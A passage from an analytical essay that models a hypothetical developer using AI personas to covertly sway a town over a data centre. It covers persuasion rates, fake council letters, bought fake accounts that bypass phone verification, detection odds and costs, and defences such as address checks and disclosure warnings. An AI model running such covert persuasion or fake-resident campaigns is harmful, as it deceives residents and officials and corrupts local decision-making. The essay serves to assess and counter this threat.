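A shift of 0.4% of the range could change the votes of more or fewer than 0.4% of adults, depending on where on the scale people move. Across 50,000 adults, an average shift of 0.0147 points adds up to 735 points. Since people answer in whole numbers, that could be 735 residents who each move up one step. The data centre gains 735 supporters if they all move from 3 to 4, but none if they all move from 1 to 2, because strong opponents have only become ordinary opponents.

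Velez and colleagues' results suggest something in between. When they treated one survey question as a ballot, an open conversation won over 21 people in 100 and the hidden arguments won over 1 in 100. At those rates, 1,500 long conversations in the town would produce about 315 new supporters, and remarks seen by 15,000 people would produce about 150. The margin of error on the 150 runs from a loss of 240 to a gain of 555. So two campaigns with the same effect on average opinion can produce different numbers of supporters. Part of the difference may arise because the averages combine three questions and the ballot used only one.

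In a result more favourable to the developer, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a British policy supported it after talking to an AI. If all 1,500 people opposed the data centre and the same share switched, 720 would support it. But the 48% includes anyone who would have changed their answer without being persuaded, so it overstates the AI's effect.

In a local election where about a quarter of voters turn out, 315 new supporters would cast about 80 votes. That could decide a very close referendum, but it wouldn't rescue an unpopular project. If 40% of adults supported the data centre at the start, the developer would need another 5,000 supporters to reach half. At 21 new supporters per 100 long conversations, that would take nearly 24,000 conversations, or almost one for every two adults in town.

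### Fifteen letters instead

The personas could write to the board instead, and they would need far fewer messages to be noticed. The median council meeting in California has 12 public speakers. University of Michigan's *City council meetings amplify broader civic voices* (2026) describes nearly 1,560 comments at about 260 meetings in 15 Michigan cities, or about six per meeting.

Those speakers are the total for a whole meeting. In Martin and Venugopal's data, the median meeting dealt with 13 issues and about half drew any public comment, so a typical item that drew comment had perhaps two speakers. Nobody seems to have counted letters in the same way, but fifteen letters on one item would probably stand out. They wouldn't necessarily look suspicious, because some meetings are much busier than others. The average number of speakers per meeting was 17.4, with a standard deviation of 18.4.

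Fifteen letters require one-hundredth as many contacts as 1,500 conversations, and they go directly to the people who decide. Most persuaded residents stay silent. If the 315 new supporters took part in council meetings at the usual rate of one voter in a thousand per year, probably none of them would speak in a given year.

The developer could try to fix this by having its personas ask residents to act. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, a conversation raised the signing rate by 13 to 20 percentage points. With the same increase, 1,500 conversations would add roughly 190 to 300 real signatures.

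Letters also have to switch enough members to change the result. One is enough on a seven-member board split 4–3, but reversing the air district's 7–5 decision would have taken two. In the Californian cities, one switch could have tied or changed the result in only about 7% of land-use votes, so even a developer who could always switch one member would rarely make a difference.

A disputed data centre is more likely than most projects to split a board. If the developer knows that the board is 4–3 against the project, and fifteen letters have a 10% chance of changing the one vote it needs, the campaign has a 10% chance of success. The same letters would succeed in less than 1% of ordinary land-use votes. The 10% is invented, because no study has measured how often letters change a council member's vote.

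### When officials check or opponents organise

Suppose the board also receives six genuine letters about the data centre, two in favour and four against. The table shows what effect the developer's fifteen letters and 1,500 conversations would have under different conditions.

| What others do | Letters in favour | Shift in the town's average opinion, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 of 21 (81%) | 0.37% |
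| Officials check addresses and discard letters from invented residents | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0.37% |
| Opponents send 40 more letters and warn residents about the personas | 17 of 61 (28%) | 0.16% |
| Both | 2 of 46 (4%) | 0.16% |

An address check destroys the fake majority but doesn't touch opinions that have already changed. It would also leave any genuine signatures in place.

The effect of a warning comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants. Disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade cut its effect by about 7 points out of 100, while a label that only identified it as an AI made no difference. Opponents would therefore need to tell their neighbours what the accounts are for, not just that they may be bots. Subtracting 7 points from an effect of about 12 leaves 5, which gives the 0.16% in the table. This assumes that everyone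 hears the warning before talking to a persona and believes it, but an accusation from the other side of a planning dispute may be less convincing than a notice on the screen.

Opponents can also persuade people. In the British experiments, ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points out of 100. If residents were equally persuasive, about 3,900 conversations between neighbours would cancel the effect of the personas' 1,500 conversations. Two hundred active opponents could have that many by talking to twenty people each.

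The developer could answer the 40 opposing letters with more fakes, and would need 43 in all to regain a majority. If each fake letter had an independent 2% chance of being detected, the chance of at least one being detected would rise from 26% with 15 letters to 58% with 43. Detecting one could lead officials to check the rest.

### What it would cost

The computing is cheap. Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks these prices, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, among the cheapest models, cost $0.10 and $0.50.

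In a long conversation, a model might read 20,000 tokens, counting its instructions and the earlier messages it rereads at each turn, and write 3,000. That costs 28 cents with Astra and about a third of a cent with the cheapest models, so all 1,500 conversations would cost $420 with Astra or about $5 with the cheapest models. Keeping 200 personas active for a year, with ten actions a day each, would cost around $32,000 with Astra or $400 with a cheap model, if each action required reading 5,000 tokens and writing 100. Models that reason at length before answering could cost several times more, but a company building a data centre could still easily afford to use them.

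Fake accounts are cheaper still. Many platforms send a text message to check that a new account belongs to someone with a phone, and a grey market sells ways past this check. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of those prices. In the year to July 2025, the average for an American account was $0.26, or $52 for 200. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large supplier and over 90% with another. At the 21% rate, 200 accounts would cost under $250, even if the buyer paid for every failed attempt. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). These prices cover only verification, not the work of making an account pass for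 a local resident.

Staff time probably costs more than the software. According to Government Technology, CiviClick's chief executive called the outreach against the gas-heater rules "grueling work at times". The consultant who hired the company hasn't said what the campaign cost.

Getting people's attention is much harder. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot, they spent $3.63 on adverts for each conversation and about five cents on running the model. At that price, 1,500 conversations would cost about $5,500. But so few people responded that the adverts would have to reach nearly 400,000 accounts, about eight times the number of adults in town. In a second trial, the team offered people $1 to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, the developer would still need to reach about 170,000 people, more than three times the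 town's adult population, so the number of residents would limit the developer long before money did.

The same team estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video adverts. But the researchers counted the chatbot's full survey effect and only 1% of the adverts' effect, the lowest guess among 12 experts they consulted. At the median guess of 14%, the adverts would cost about $7 per vote. A developer who wants to change opinions might therefore do better with ordinary advertising, which is also legal and doesn't have to be hidden.

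### Which numbers matter most

The next table changes one input at a time for the campaign of long conversations and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value used | Where it comes from | Range tried | Resulting shift, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults reached | 30% | Assumed | 3% to 100% | 0.04% to 1.2% |
| Share of those who hold a full conversation | 10% | Assumed | 0.4% to 20% | 0.01% to 0.7% |
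| Effect of a conversation | 0.49 points | Measured, for basic income | 0.30 to 1.1 points | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 100% | Set to show the result before fading | 14% to 58% | 0.05% to 0.2% |

The two assumed inputs change the answer most, by a factor of roughly 30 to 50. The measured effect changes it by a factor of about four, even with a generous range. The upper end of that range comes from a separate test that Velez and colleagues ran on Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys. In that test, one of the models behind their assistant moved opinion by 0.815 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of the open conversation in the main study. The effect may be larger because people who regularly take surveys are easier to persuade.

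The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point more generally. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A better model would therefore help the developer less than a popular local group would.

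The assumption that a tenth of the people reached will hold a full conversation looks especially generous. If residents responded as rarely as people did to the unpaid chatbot advert, reaching 15,000 of them would produce 57 conversations and about 12 new supporters. Personas would probably do better than an advert, but nobody knows by how much.

The formula also leaves out how residents influence one another's opinions. If each of the 1,500 repeated the argument to two friends, and each friend's opinion shifted a quarter as much, the total effect would grow by half. An apparent majority could also keep opponents quiet without changing the average opinion.

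Whether the fifteen letters would work depends mainly on how often officials believe invented residents and how often a letter changes a vote. Researchers haven't measured either, though they have measured how many people usually comment and how often votes are close. The chance that officials believe the letters could fall from nearly certain to almost zero if the board starts checking addresses.

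Researchers could narrow down the most important unknown for persuasion without deceiving anyone. They could count how many members of real town groups reply when a genuine newcomer posts about a local dispute, and how many of those replies turn into a conversation.
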